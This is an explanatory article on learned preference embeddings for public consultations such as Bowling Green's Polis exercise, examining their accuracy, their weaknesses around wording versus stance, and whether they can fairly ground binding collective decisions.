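# Learned preference embeddings and binding collective decisions

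## What preference embeddings are and what they are used for

A preference embedding is a map of opinions that software learns from data. It represents people and statements as points in one mathematical space, aiming to put each person near the statements they would endorse. Organisers of large public consultations use opinion maps to find groups and common ground among thousands of participants. The same maps could also be used to choose policies, but people disagree about whether they should be.

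A consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, shows why such a map is useful. In February and March 2025, the government of surrounding Warren County asked people what the area should look like in 2050. Adults used Polis, an open-source platform for large consultations, to submit ideas anonymously and vote "yes", "no" or "pass/unsure" on other people's ideas, as the Bowling Green Daily News explained in *BG 2050*. The ideas included attracting a Trader Joe's, easing traffic and passing a local Fairness Ordinance, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050*. Over 33 days, 7,890 residents gave 1,034,868 responses, and the final report covered 3,940 distinct ideas, according to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*.

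The million votes come to about 131 per person, or roughly 3% of the ideas. It is normal for most votes to be missing. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session. Where organisers kept admitting new statements, the median participant answered about 15% of those available. In Taiwan's consultation on ridesharing, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 comments, or about 5% (*Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 2022).

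Missing votes make it hard to tell who agrees with whom. If every Bowling Green resident had voted on 131 ideas drawn at random, two residents would have had about four ideas in common. The same calculation for Taiwan gives about half a comment per pair, so many pairs would have no votes to compare. Ranking statements by approval avoids this comparison but can leave out the views of a large minority. In an example from *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 51% of the public agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, so a list of the most approved comments would contain only the first set. To avoid this, a platform has to know which groups exist, and it can't identify them without estimating the votes that people never cast.

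### People and statements as points

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose the horizontal axis of a map runs from protecting farmland (negative numbers) to building housing (positive numbers), and the vertical axis from less public spending to more. An imaginary resident who leans mildly towards housing and mildly towards spending sits at (1, 1). Here are three proposals she has not voted on:

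| Proposal | Position | Distance from her | Cosine similarity | Modelled utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to pay for starter homes downtown | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.95 | −1 |
| A county fund to protect farmland | (−1, 1) | 2.0 | 0.00 | −4 |
| Build public housing on every farm | (3, 3) | 2.8 | 1.00 | −8 |

Distance here means straight-line distance. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two points from the centre of the map and ignores how far out they lie. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The two measures can give very different rankings. Building on every farm lies in exactly the direction this resident leans, so it ranks first by cosine similarity, but it ranks last by distance because it goes much further than she would.

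The last column of the table comes from the ideal-point model. A person's ideal point is the position the model treats as the one she likes best, and her utility for a statement falls as its distance from that point grows. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, use the negative squared distance:

$$U(v,j) = -\lVert u_v - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $u_v$ is the ideal point of person $v$ and $x_j$ is the position of statement $j$. To find $u_v$ they take an anchor, a text that the person wrote, and compute where it falls in the space. A prediction then takes three steps: place the anchor, place the new statement, measure the distance. A map built only from votes cannot place a statement until someone has voted on it. A map built from text can, which is a large part of its appeal.

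Real preference embeddings have more than two axes. Blair and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at about twenty. Nobody labels the axes in advance. An analyst may name an axis afterwards from the statements at its two ends, but the name is an interpretation.

Preference embeddings differ from ordinary text embeddings, which search engines and similar software use to find passages on the same subject. "The county should redevelop the riverfront" and "The county should not redevelop the riverfront" share a topic and nearly every word, so an ordinary embedding may well place them close together, even though hardly anyone would endorse both. Blair and colleagues therefore retrain the embedding software so that stance counts for more than wording.

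Utility in this model is latent, meaning that nobody observes it. A platform has only stated preferences, which are what a person wrote, rated or voted for on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Such a comparison ranks X above Y but does not show by how much. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should use only the ranking, because they could not measure pleasure accurately. Later theorists, including John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found formal ways to represent the strength of preferences numerically, though they constructed the numbers to fit the preferences and did not measure pleasure.

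An embedding again expresses preferences as amounts. The scores of −1 and −8 in the table put starter homes seven units above building on every farm, but a voting record contains no such units. The map also ranks every pair of statements for each person, even though people often have no ranking of their own. They may not have thought about a question yet, or may find two goods impossible to weigh against each other.

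### Where the idea comes from

Preference embeddings grew out of three older lines of work. In the late 1970s Jean-François Steiner developed semiometry, in which people rated how much they liked 200 to 300 words on a seven-point scale. A statistical method then reduced each person's ratings to a few underlying dimensions, one of which seemed to contrast duty with pleasure, as Revel and Pénigaud (2025) recount in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. Similarly, from the 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal estimated legislators' ideal points from their recorded votes, and others later estimated parties' positions from manifestos and speeches. The third line is commercial recommender systems, used by firms such as Netflix and Amazon, which learn positions for customers and products from past behaviour and use them to predict what a customer will like next. According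 to Gelauff, Polis borrowed from the recommender systems of dating apps and gig platforms.

Preference embeddings draw on methods used to recommend films and analyze legislators' votes. A customer can ignore a film recommendation, and a bad one wastes only an evening. Legislators vote repeatedly and on the record as part of their job, so they give a model far more data than a resident who answers a few dozen statements in one sitting.

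### Five degrees of use

How accurate a map needs to be depends on how people use it. The five uses below are ordered by how much influence they give the map, from least to most.

1. Describing opinions. An analyst reports which groups exist, what divides them and where they agree. Bowling Green's public report, which WNKY's *What Could BG Be?* describes as covering 12 topics and 70 subtopics, is a use of this kind, although there a language model sorted the ideas and no preference embedding was involved.

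2. Choosing what participants see. Under the routing rule that Polis adopted in 2018, a statement far from the centre of the map comes up more often, other things being equal. Gelauff found that a bug suspended the rule from March 2025 to July 2026. A map with this job influences the votes that will later redraw it. Blair and colleagues propose another job of the same sort: composing discussion groups so that each contains a chosen amount of disagreement.

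3. Setting an agenda. The map helps to determine which proposals reach the people who decide. A platform might use it to cut 4,000 ideas to a shortlist of ten, with a place for every large group.

4. Advising a decision-maker. An official looks at the results, weighs them against cost, law and her own judgment, and remains free to do something else.

5. Deciding. A fixed rule turns positions on the map into an outcome. The county could, for instance, fund whichever project has the smallest total distance to all residents' ideal points. The result would be a binding decision, one that takes effect on people whether or not they agree with it.

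Agenda-setting is easy to underrate. If a preference map is used to cut 4,000 ideas to a shortlist of ten, the council still votes freely and makes the binding decision, but it cannot choose any of the other 3,990 ideas.

Advising and deciding can be hard to tell apart in practice, because officials use similar words for "informing" a binding decision and for being its basis. In Warren County, volunteers in eight groups reviewed the results alongside their own brainstorming and analysis, and a consulting team then merged the groups' recommendations into nine priority initiatives, according to the county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The county's planning commission calls the resulting vision document "the basis for a new comprehensive plan" in its *Summer 2026 Newsletter*. The commission's staff also re-sorted the million votes into the plan's own categories and scheduled meetings and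 surveys on draft goals before the plan's completion, which they expect by the end of 2027. On that account the votes inform the plan, since its basis is a document that people wrote, argued over and could have written differently.

One decision came closer to being based on the map. The county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had "over 80% positive feedback". The county approached the federal government for funding based on that priority, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*, a case study written with AI assistance. That request bound nobody, but a county that spent its own money with no other reason to offer would be basing its decision on the map. A workable test is whether officials could still defend the decision on other grounds if the map had come out differently. If they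 could, the map informed the decision; otherwise, the map was its basis, whoever signed the papers.

The riverfront figure also appears to be a count of votes that people cast. A preference embedding would add votes that software predicted for people who never saw the question, so an official who quoted 80% support would be quoting a forecast.

### The warning that frames the debate

A clear statement against using preference embeddings to make binding decisions comes from people who build them. Blair and colleagues end their May 2026 paper with a short passage on limitations, where they call a preference embedding an imperfect representation that can support sense-making. Sense-making means using the embedding as a map to find groups, disagreements and common ground, with no decision following automatically. They write that the embedding "should not be treated as a perfect representation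 of any individual's considered judgment", which is the view a person holds after learning the relevant facts, hearing other views and reflecting. They also write that "it should not be used as a basis for binding decisions", citing a 2026 article by the political theorists Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud, whose 2025 working paper had already called binding uses "dangerously misguided".

The passage contains three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

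The evidence so far covers only part of the claim that a map can support sense-making. With votes on the topic to learn from, the best method in Blair and colleagues' paper correctly picked which of two statements a participant had rated higher about 78% of the time. Without such votes, their retrained model was right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures make it likely that nearby points on the map tend to reflect similar preferences. Showing that the map helps anyone understand a public would also require evidence that participants recognise themselves in the groups it shows, that those groups persist after a reasonable change in the software's settings, and that readers get a more accurate picture than they would from a plain list of popular statements.

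The word "perfect" makes the claim about considered judgment nearly trivial, since no poll, ballot or interview represents anyone perfectly either. A more interesting claim is that the map is too poor a guide to considered judgment to rely on, but Blair and colleagues did not test that. Their data include what people wrote and how they voted or rated, but not their views after further study and discussion. A proper test would place people on a map, give them time, information and opposing arguments, ask them again, and check whether the map had predicted the second set of answers or only the first.

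The claim about binding decisions is about what people ought to do, so accuracy figures alone can't establish it. One argument for it is that the errors are too large, or fall too heavily on some groups, for decisions that people cannot refuse. That argument needs a comparison with the alternatives, because elections and representatives also reflect the public's views imperfectly, and it weakens as the maps improve. The other argument is that even a very accurate map would lack something a binding decision requires, such as a procedure that citizens can understand and contest. Revel and Pénigaud mainly make this second argument, and if they are right, better accuracy would do little to make the maps suitable for binding decisions.

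Blair and colleagues do not say which argument they mean. The argument from error supports a provisional ban, which a government could lift under stated conditions, while the argument from principle supports a standing one. Either ban needs a definition of "basis", and agenda-setting is the hard case. The same paper suggests using the geometry to select slates of representative statements. If a slate like that became the list of options on a ballot, voters would make the binding decision, but only among options selected using the geometry.

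## How written opinions are turned into distances

Software called an encoder reads a text and outputs a vector of several hundred numbers that serves as the text's position. Blair and colleagues mainly use sentence-T5-XL, a free general-purpose encoder from 2022, and they open with an example that it gets wrong. A participant's original statement, the anchor, is that something "should be legal" and that religion has no place in the politics of a free society. One rewrite reverses this view by changing only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place." Another paraphrases it as the view that legislation has to stay secular to secure freedom. The encoder gives the anchor a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the reversed statement and 0.82 with the paraphrase, so a map built from these numbers places the participant closer to the opposite view than to a paraphrase of her own.

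### Wording and stance in one number

Sentence-T5-XL outputs vectors of length one, so the cosine similarity of two texts is the inner product of their vectors, calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. Blair and colleagues assume that, on a given topic, a small set of directions in the space, which they call the preference subspace, carries stance. The remaining directions carry what they call nuisance, such as wording and style. The two sets lie at right angles, so the similarity of two texts is the sum of a preference part and a nuisance part.

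A prediction compares two similarities. Take a triplet made of an anchor $a$, a statement $p$ that the participant rated higher and a statement $n$ that she rated lower. The model is right if the margin between them is positive:

$$s(a,p)-s(a,n)=\underbrace{\langle \psi_S(a),\,\psi_S(p)-\psi_S(n)\rangle}_{\Delta_S\ \text{(preference)}}+\underbrace{\langle \psi_\perp(a),\,\psi_\perp(p)-\psi_\perp(n)\rangle}_{\Delta_T\ \text{(nuisance)}}$$

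Here $\psi_S$ is the part of a text's vector inside the preference subspace and $\psi_\perp$ is the rest.

In the opening example, the margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stance contributes +0.10 and wording contributes −0.15. Cosine similarity counts both in full, so the ranking is wrong. Giving wording half weight would make the margin 0.10 − 0.075 = +0.025, which produces the correct ranking. The method reduces the weight on wording without knowing which directions represent wording and which represent stance.

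Under the ideal-point model, the margin in utility is twice $\Delta_S$ plus a term for how far each statement lies from the centre of the preference subspace. Cosine omits this distance term and adds $\Delta_T$, which has no counterpart in utility.

The encoder outputs only the total. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why the split is hard to recover. Under standard assumptions, if a model learns its hidden factors from text alone, rotating its axes gives a different model that fits the text equally well. An axis that looks like stance may therefore be a blend of stance, topic and length. More unlabelled text can't settle which it is, so the analyst needs something else, such as labels or deliberately altered texts.

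Real votes alone don't establish that embedding distance reflects stance either. Blair and colleagues used votes from Polis and from Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. They sorted pairs of anchors and statements into five bands by cosine similarity. Participants approved of statements in the most similar band 15 to 20 percentage points more often than statements in the least similar one. But people who share a view often share vocabulary too, so an encoder that matched words and ignored stance could produce the same pattern.

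### Setting wording against stance

To separate the two explanations, the team built "hard triplets". They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite real participants' texts as in the opening example, pairing each original, or anchor, with a reversal in nearly the same words and a paraphrase in different words. On 875 of these triplets, sentence-T5-XL placed the paraphrase closer to the anchor than the reversal 48.3% of the time, about as often as chance. Three other popular encoders did far worse, with e5-large-v2 at 26.7%, all-mpnet-base-v2 at 8.2% and BGE-large at 6.3%. On real votes, the same four encoders score between 58% and 65%.

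Blair and colleagues conclude from this drop that cosine's apparent success at capturing preferences on natural data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. That conclusion is probably too strong, because hard triplets are extreme by design. The team measured word overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts, in a batch of similar triplets. Overlap with the anchors was 0.70 for the reversals and 0.12 for the paraphrases. An encoder could carry a fair amount of information about stance and still fail when the wording favors the reversals this strongly.

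Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, provides some direct evidence for this reading. He tested nine encoder set-ups on a different task, telling faithful restatements from reversals. When the reversals were worded much like the original and the restatements were worded very differently, every set-up almost always failed, scoring the restatement higher at most 4% of the time. When reversals and restatements had the same word overlap with the original, the two strongest encoders scored the restatement higher 79 to 90% of the time. One of them was a BGE model, from the family that did worst on the hard triplets. With only ten pairs per condition, the exact rates mean little, but the size of the swing is hard to attribute to chance. The encoders seem to capture stance, but plain cosine similarity lets wording outweigh it.

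### Training on conflicting sentences

The remedy is to train the encoder on cases where wording is a misleading guide to opinion. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues, had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, from strongly for to strongly against, and had GPT-4o turn a sample of the opinions into hard triplets. None of this text came from the consultations they later used to test the encoder.

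Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that converts a margin $m$ into the probability that the person prefers $p$ to $n$:

$$\Pr(p \succ n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \text{loss}=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction, and it shrinks as the margin in favour of the right statement grows. For the opening example, the margin of −0.05 gives a loss of about 0.718. After training, the similarities are 0.79 for the reversal and 0.81 for the paraphrase. The paraphrase now correctly ranks just above the reversal, with a margin of +0.02 and a loss of about 0.683.

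A theorem explains why this kind of training should help. Consider scorers that count the preference part in some fixed way, giving $\Delta_B$, and multiply the nuisance part by a weight $\lambda$. Plain cosine has $\lambda = 1$. The average loss is

$$R(B,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta_B-\lambda\Delta_T}\right)\right]$$

Theorem 1 in the paper states that $R(B,\lambda)<R(B,1)$ for every $0\le\lambda<1$, meaning that any reduction in the weight on wording lowers the average loss. The theorem requires that the nuisance part doesn't help the right answer on average. More exactly, when the three texts' positions in the preference subspace are held fixed, the average of $\Delta_T$ over everything else must be at most zero, and strictly negative for some share of the triplets.

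At $\lambda=0$, wording has no weight. Increasing $\lambda$ slightly adds a quantity that tends to be negative, which shrinks the margin and raises the loss, so the loss curve slopes upward at zero. The loss is also convex in $\lambda$, so its slope never decreases. The loss therefore rises from $\lambda=0$ to $\lambda=1$, and every smaller value of $\lambda$ in that range gives a lower loss than $\lambda=1$.

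The theorem covers only triplets that meet its condition, and the researchers construct their triplets to meet it. On natural data, where shared wording tends to help, the same calculation with the sign reversed favours keeping some weight on it. The upward slope at zero also means that on hard triplets the loss keeps falling as $\lambda$ drops below zero, so the best scorer for them would penalise shared wording, which is also a mistake. Blair and colleagues know this and stop training early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets, which takes under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The theorem gives the direction in which to change $\lambda$, but when to stop and whether real participants benefit are empirical questions.

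The experiments support the mechanism. An encoder trained on triplets where shared stance and shared wording went together, as they usually do in ordinary text, reached only 59.3% accuracy on hard triplets, compared with 80.0% for one trained on triplets where they conflicted. Swapping the right and wrong answers in 10% of the training triplets lowered accuracy on hard triplets by three points and barely changed results on real votes. Swapping half of them left the encoder performing about as it had before training. Replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model or with one from Anthropic made little difference, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how one model generates opposite opinions.

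### A projection learned from votes

Where participants have already voted on a topic, there is a simpler option. It leaves the encoder alone and learns a table of numbers, $L$, that compresses each text's vector into twenty coordinates. The predicted utility of statement $j$ for participant $v$ is then

$$U(v,j)=-\left\lVert L^{\top}\psi(a_v)-L^{\top}\psi(x_j)\right\rVert^2$$

which is the ideal-point model with the axes chosen to fit votes. Training adjusts $L$ by the same Bradley-Terry loss until statements that participants rated higher lie closer to their anchors. In the opening example the separation becomes dramatic: the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.99 with the anchor and the reversal −0.74.

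About 50 labelled comparisons on a topic are enough for the projection to match the tuned encoder, and accuracy stops improving at around 1,000. The match supports the point about buried information, since a projection can only pick out what the encoder has already recorded.

Twenty coordinates can't capture every possible pattern of opinion. Zeitlin and Coupette cite an earlier result that distances can reproduce any set of rankings exactly if there are at least as many dimensions as voters, or as options minus one, whichever is smaller. For the largest dataset here, that would mean 222 dimensions. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* adds that for some arbitrary sets of preferences, even a close approximation needs a number of dimensions that is a substantial fraction of the number of people or options. Real opinions have more structure than arbitrary ones. Accuracy levels off at twenty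 dimensions, which is a good sign, but it could also mean that the votes are too few and too noisy to reveal finer differences.

### The test

Blair and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets with 1,462 participants, 3,958 statements and about 1.46 million triplets. Three datasets are surveys, two on abortion and one on chatbot personalisation, in which people wrote about their views and then rated AI-written statements. Three are Remesh discussions of campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble. Five are Polis conversations, including one from Bowling Green that predates the 2025 consultation. Below, "natural accuracy" means triplet accuracy on real ratings and votes, averaged over the datasets.

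| Method | Natural (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence-T5-XL, unchanged | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| Tuned on hard triplets | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| Projection learned from votes | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Tuned, then projected | 78.0 | 87.4 |

Tuning improves the results greatly on artificial sentences and modestly on real votes. The same holds for the other three encoders, whose accuracy on real votes rose by one to three points. Statements that nearly copy another's wording but reverse its stance cause only a small share of the errors in predicting real votes, presumably because people rarely write them.

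The test is smaller than the figure of 1.46 million triplets makes it sound. Bowling Green supplies 1.36 million of them from 222 people, or about 6,100 each, because every statement a person liked forms a triplet with every statement they disliked. These triplets overlap heavily and provide much less information than the same number of separate judgments would. The averages give each dataset equal weight, which stops Bowling Green from dominating but makes very small datasets count as much as large ones. The other four Polis datasets have between 11 and 19 participants each, and the 19 people held back for testing across all four determine four elevenths of the headline average. Without those datasets, the gain from tuning would fall from 3.4 points to 2.3.

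Results from the small sets are unreliable. In the universal basic income conversation, for example, which had five test participants, tuning lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 61.9% when every triplet counted equally, but raised it from 55.0% to 58.0% when every participant counted equally. For comparison, the median conversation among the 119 that Gelauff analysed had 332 participants.

The projection's 77.6% accuracy may overstate how well it predicts individual preferences. The researchers divided the data by participant, so the test used new people but mostly the same statements. One abortion survey had only five statements, and the projection had learned from other people's ratings of the same five. Some of its accuracy may therefore reflect which statements are popular with everyone rather than where an individual stands. Comparing the projection with a rule that always predicts the more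 popular statement would help test this, but the published comparisons cover only embeddings and ways of scoring them. The projection did well on the hard triplets, which include texts that nobody had voted on, but they are too artificial to stand in for a new proposal.

The other reason is that participants in the second abortion survey wrote only explanations of their ratings, so their anchors consist of text about the same statements the model has to rank. In a separate check of how similarity tracks the ratings, the team removed a participant's explanation of a statement before predicting her rating of it, but they describe no such step for the main test. The projection does best on the two abortion surveys, at 88.3% and 85.5%, and reaches 67.0% on the Remesh discussion of foreign intervention. A consultation in which people comment first and then vote on other people's ideas looks more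 like the Remesh case.

### What the rates mean for one person

If a resident has a clear order of preference among ten shortlisted proposals, a model has 45 pairs to order correctly. At the average rates, the unchanged encoder would reverse about 16 of them, the tuned one 14 and the projection ten. To identify her favourite, a model would have to correctly order all nine pairs that include it.

Choosing among proposals may also be harder than the test. Participants on Remesh and Polis only agree or disagree, so in eight of the 11 datasets each triplet pairs a statement the person approved of with one she rejected. A council dividing a budget more often must choose between two things people like. Such choices are common. Gelauff found that 82% of Polis statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. If a resident approves of both the bus route and the library, her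 votes don't show which she prefers, so the model can't learn her preference from them and a researcher can't use them to check it.

Tuning the encoder raises accuracy on average but lowers it for some people. Blair and colleagues compared the tuned encoder with the unchanged one for each of the 442 participants in the test. Accuracy rose for 51.6% of them (about 228 people), stayed the same for 17.2% and fell for 31.2% (about 138 people). The average gain was 2.0 points and the median 0.9. The overall improvement is very unlikely to be luck, with a p-value of about 3 in a billion, but it is small for most people.

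It matters who those 138 people are. If they are scattered at random, their losses are noise that would mostly average out in a large consultation. If they write in a second language, or hold positions that few people hold together, tuning makes the map less accurate for a group it may already represent badly. The published results are broken down only by dataset, so readers can't tell which is the case.

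### Where the remaining errors come from

The team took 913 of the tuned model's mistakes, at most five per participant, and had GPT-4o sort them into categories:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The wrong statement resembles the anchor on the surface | 61.0% |
| The anchor reveals too little about the person's view | 20.5% |
| The statements differ by a fine shade of values | 16.9% |
| Other | 1.6% |

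Reliance on wording is still the largest source of error, even after training designed to remove it. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o also wrote the hard triplets, and Blair and colleagues report no human check of its sorting. They also spread the sample across datasets, so the percentages don't describe the errors in any one consultation.

Lack of text is the harder problem to fix, because no encoder can recover an opinion the person didn't express. It accounts for 73% of the sampled errors from Bowling Green but only 6% in the surveys, where people wrote more. Polis asks for statements of at most 140 characters. Someone who writes "Fix the traffic on Scottsville Road" reveals almost nothing about taxes, zoning or the Fairness Ordinance, yet the model has to place her with respect to all of them. The team suggests encouraging people to write more or helping them put their preferences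 into words.

An anchor can also misrepresent its author's opinion. Polis records authors as agreeing with whatever they submit, without asking them. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict how they would have voted on their own statements. He could do this for 6,980 statements, and he predicted disagreement for 18.5% of them. Some of these predictions will be wrong, but people do submit statements they disagree with, to test a view or see how others react. An embedding that uses such a statement as an anchor places its author too close to people who hold the opposite view.

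People who write nothing have no anchor. For the Polis data, Blair and colleagues kept only participants who had written at least one comment and voted on at least five by others. The method made this unavoidable, but writers probably differ from people who only vote, and may well hold stronger or more consistent views. A platform would need another way to find the positions of people who don't write, such as inferring them from votes, and the accuracy rates apply only to the writers.

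### Newer encoders and rival methods

Switching to a newer encoder doesn't solve the problem. Blair and colleagues compared 25 embedding models, and none matched the 65.2% of the unchanged sentence-T5-XL from 2022. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9%, and Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, scored 60.5%. A model that other researchers had trained to separate opposing stances scored 58.5%. Companies that sell encoders compete mainly on search, where stance matters little.

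Retraining a larger encoder looks more promising, though it can make the encoder worse at matching the claim. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well encoders find arguments for or against a claim. Before training, 39.7% of what Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved was on the right topic but took the wrong stance. Training on reversed arguments cut this to 2%. On a separate dataset, however, results with the right stance but about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. They call this topical collapse. Adding off-topic examples and artificial reversals to the training partly corrected it.

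The same thing could happen to a preference embedding. Most of the 11 datasets concern a single issue, so an encoder could become somewhat worse at distinguishing topics without this showing in the averages. That would matter in a county-wide consultation covering dozens of issues, where the encoder might place opposition to a bypass closer to opposition to a library.

Another approach is to predict agreement directly, without the map. In the system in *AI and Collective Decisions (2026)*, a language model reads a transcript of what a participant has said and predicts, from 0 to 100, how much she would agree with a recommendation. Because the model reads both texts together, it should be more likely to notice a "not", but it could still miss one. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models gave the same answer to a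 question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, for instance naming Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. Those questions were factual, so the rates may not carry over to opinions. A platform can also predict missing votes by statistical inference, as Remesh already does according to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation (2026)*. A useful experiment would compare all of these methods on the same participants and statements. Nobody seems to have published one yet, nor an independent replication of Blair and colleagues' results.

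### Writing a proposal to suit the map

If distance depends partly on wording, someone who drafts proposals could gain apparent support by choosing words. This is an inference from the results so far, and it appears that no published study has tested it on a preference embedding, but the steps are simple. Polis organisers often publish their data, and the tuned encoder is free to download. A drafter could write fifty versions of one proposal, compute the distance from each version to every participant's anchor, and submit the version with the smallest total distance. All fifty versions would describe the same policy and differ only in the nuisance part, so predicted support would rise without any participant changing her mind.

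A less honest drafter could borrow the vocabulary of the people most likely to object. In a plan to sell a park, they might write of protecting green space for future generations, as the park's defenders do. Results on the hard triplets suggest that this would sometimes work, since the tuned encoder still ranks a reversal above a paraphrase one time in five, and tuning and projection together fail about one time in eight.

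No one knows how large the effect would be. Hard triplets copy an anchor almost word for word, but a drafter has to write one text for thousands of anchors and so can't match any of them as closely. Real voters also respond to phrasing, so some of the predicted gain might be real. To measure how much a drafter could exploit, researchers could hold a policy fixed, vary its wording, and subtract the change in actual votes from the change in predicted support.

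An official who checked the map against past votes would probably miss the weakness. On natural data, the projection on the unchanged encoder scores 77.6% and the projection on the tuned one scores 78.0%, but on hard triplets they score 81.1% and 87.4%. Blair and colleagues suspect that fitting to ordinary votes picks up a few directions that reflect wording, because those directions help on ordinary text. They would stop helping if someone wrote a proposal to exploit them.

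Participants' own texts can also shift. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion (2026)* describes a post whose author fondly asks Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop emailing and promises to vote for her anyway. The post's opinion score rose from 0.718 to 0.984 after a language model rewrote it. That score comes from a different kind of software, and a rewrite can change a text's meaning as well as its tone. Still, if many residents polished their comments with the same assistant, their anchors could move together without any of them intending it.

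Li and colleagues propose two defences that a platform could adapt. It could rewrite every text to a standard length and neutral style before computing positions, or it could compare each text with a version that has the opinion removed and use the difference. Either would make it harder for a drafter to shift a proposal's position through wording alone. Both also rely on a language model to rewrite what people wrote, so the model's biases would affect the position of every participant and proposal.

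## Why the calibration of distances is hard to check

Triplet accuracy measures whether a map puts one person's preferences in the right order. But many methods for choosing a policy add up distances or compare one person's distance with another's. These methods require calibrated distances, meaning that equal differences in distance stand for equal differences in utility, both for one person and across people. A map could order every pair of statements correctly and still be so badly calibrated that these methods choose the wrong policy.

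### Same rankings, different winners

Imagine a town with three residents that can afford one of two projects, X or Y. Two maps put the residents at these distances from the projects:

| | Map A, to X | Map A, to Y | Map B, to X | Map B, to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cam | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

In both maps Ann and Ben are closer to X and Cam is closer to Y, so the rankings and the triplet accuracy are the same. In map A, Y has the smaller total distance because Ann and Ben hardly mind which project the town builds, while Cam minds a lot. In map B, X has the smaller total because Cam is the one who hardly minds. If map B is right but the town uses map A, it will build Y, which Ann and Ben like much less than X, even though Cam is nearly indifferent.

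A map can therefore be right or wrong about three things. The first is order, such as whether Ann prefers X to Y. The second is the size of the gaps, such as whether Ann's preference for X over Y is ten times as strong as her preference for Y over another project. The third is how gaps compare between people, such as whether Cam's preference for Y is stronger than Ann's for X. A map can be right about one of these and still be wrong about the next.

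Ordinary voting rules need only the order. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes several, including plurality voting, which counts first choices, and the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on every ballot. The Borda count treats each step down a ballot as equally large, but that is part of the rule and not a measurement of anyone's utility. Blair and colleagues suggest three geometric rules for choosing a slate of $k$ statements. Here is what they and a majority vote would choose for the town, where $k$ is 1:

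| Rule | What it looks for | What the map must get right | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The project that more people prefer | Order | X | X |
| k-median | The smallest total distance | Gaps, compared between people | Y | X |
| k-center | The smallest distance for whoever is farthest away | Levels of distance, compared between people | Y | X |
| Proportionally fair clustering | A slate with no large group that would all prefer the same omitted statement | Order | Either | Either |

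The k-median and k-center rules need different kinds of comparison. Adding 10 to both of Cam's distances would leave the k-median winner unchanged, because both totals would rise by 10. The same change would switch the k-center winner in map B from X to Y, because Cam would be the farthest from either project. Squaring every distance cannot change a k-center winner but can change a k-median one. For example, if one project is at distances 3 and 0 from two people and another is at distance 2 from both, the plain totals are 3 and 4, but the squared totals are 9 and 8.

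This matters because Blair and colleagues model utility as the negative squared distance, while k-median adds up unsquared distances. An organiser has to pick one, and she can't use rankings to choose, because squaring the distances leaves every ranking unchanged.

The definition of proportional fairness looks safest because it only compares distances within one person at a time. Under the standard definition, a group objects to a slate of $k$ statements if it contains at least $1/k$ of the participants and every member is closer to the same omitted statement than to anything on the slate. With one project and three residents, all three would have to object together, so either project passes. But a perfectly fair slate doesn't always exist, and the usual method for finding a nearly fair one grows circles around all the statements at the same speed until one contains enough people. The resulting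 slate therefore depends on comparing distances between people.

### What choices reveal about the size of a gap

The Bradley-Terry model, which Blair and colleagues use in training, connects gaps to choices. With the noise in a person's choices written out, the formula is

$$\Pr(X \succ Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_X-U_Y)/s}}$$

where $s$ is larger for someone whose choices are less consistent. Suppose Ann picks X over Y 73% of the time. A utility gap of 1 with $s=1$ gives 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with $s=2$. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would settle its value. Here the ratio of gap to noise is identifiable and the gap itself is not. The usual version of the model sets $s$ to 1 for everybody. If an analyst fitted it to each resident separately, someone who answered in a hurry would look like someone who cared less.

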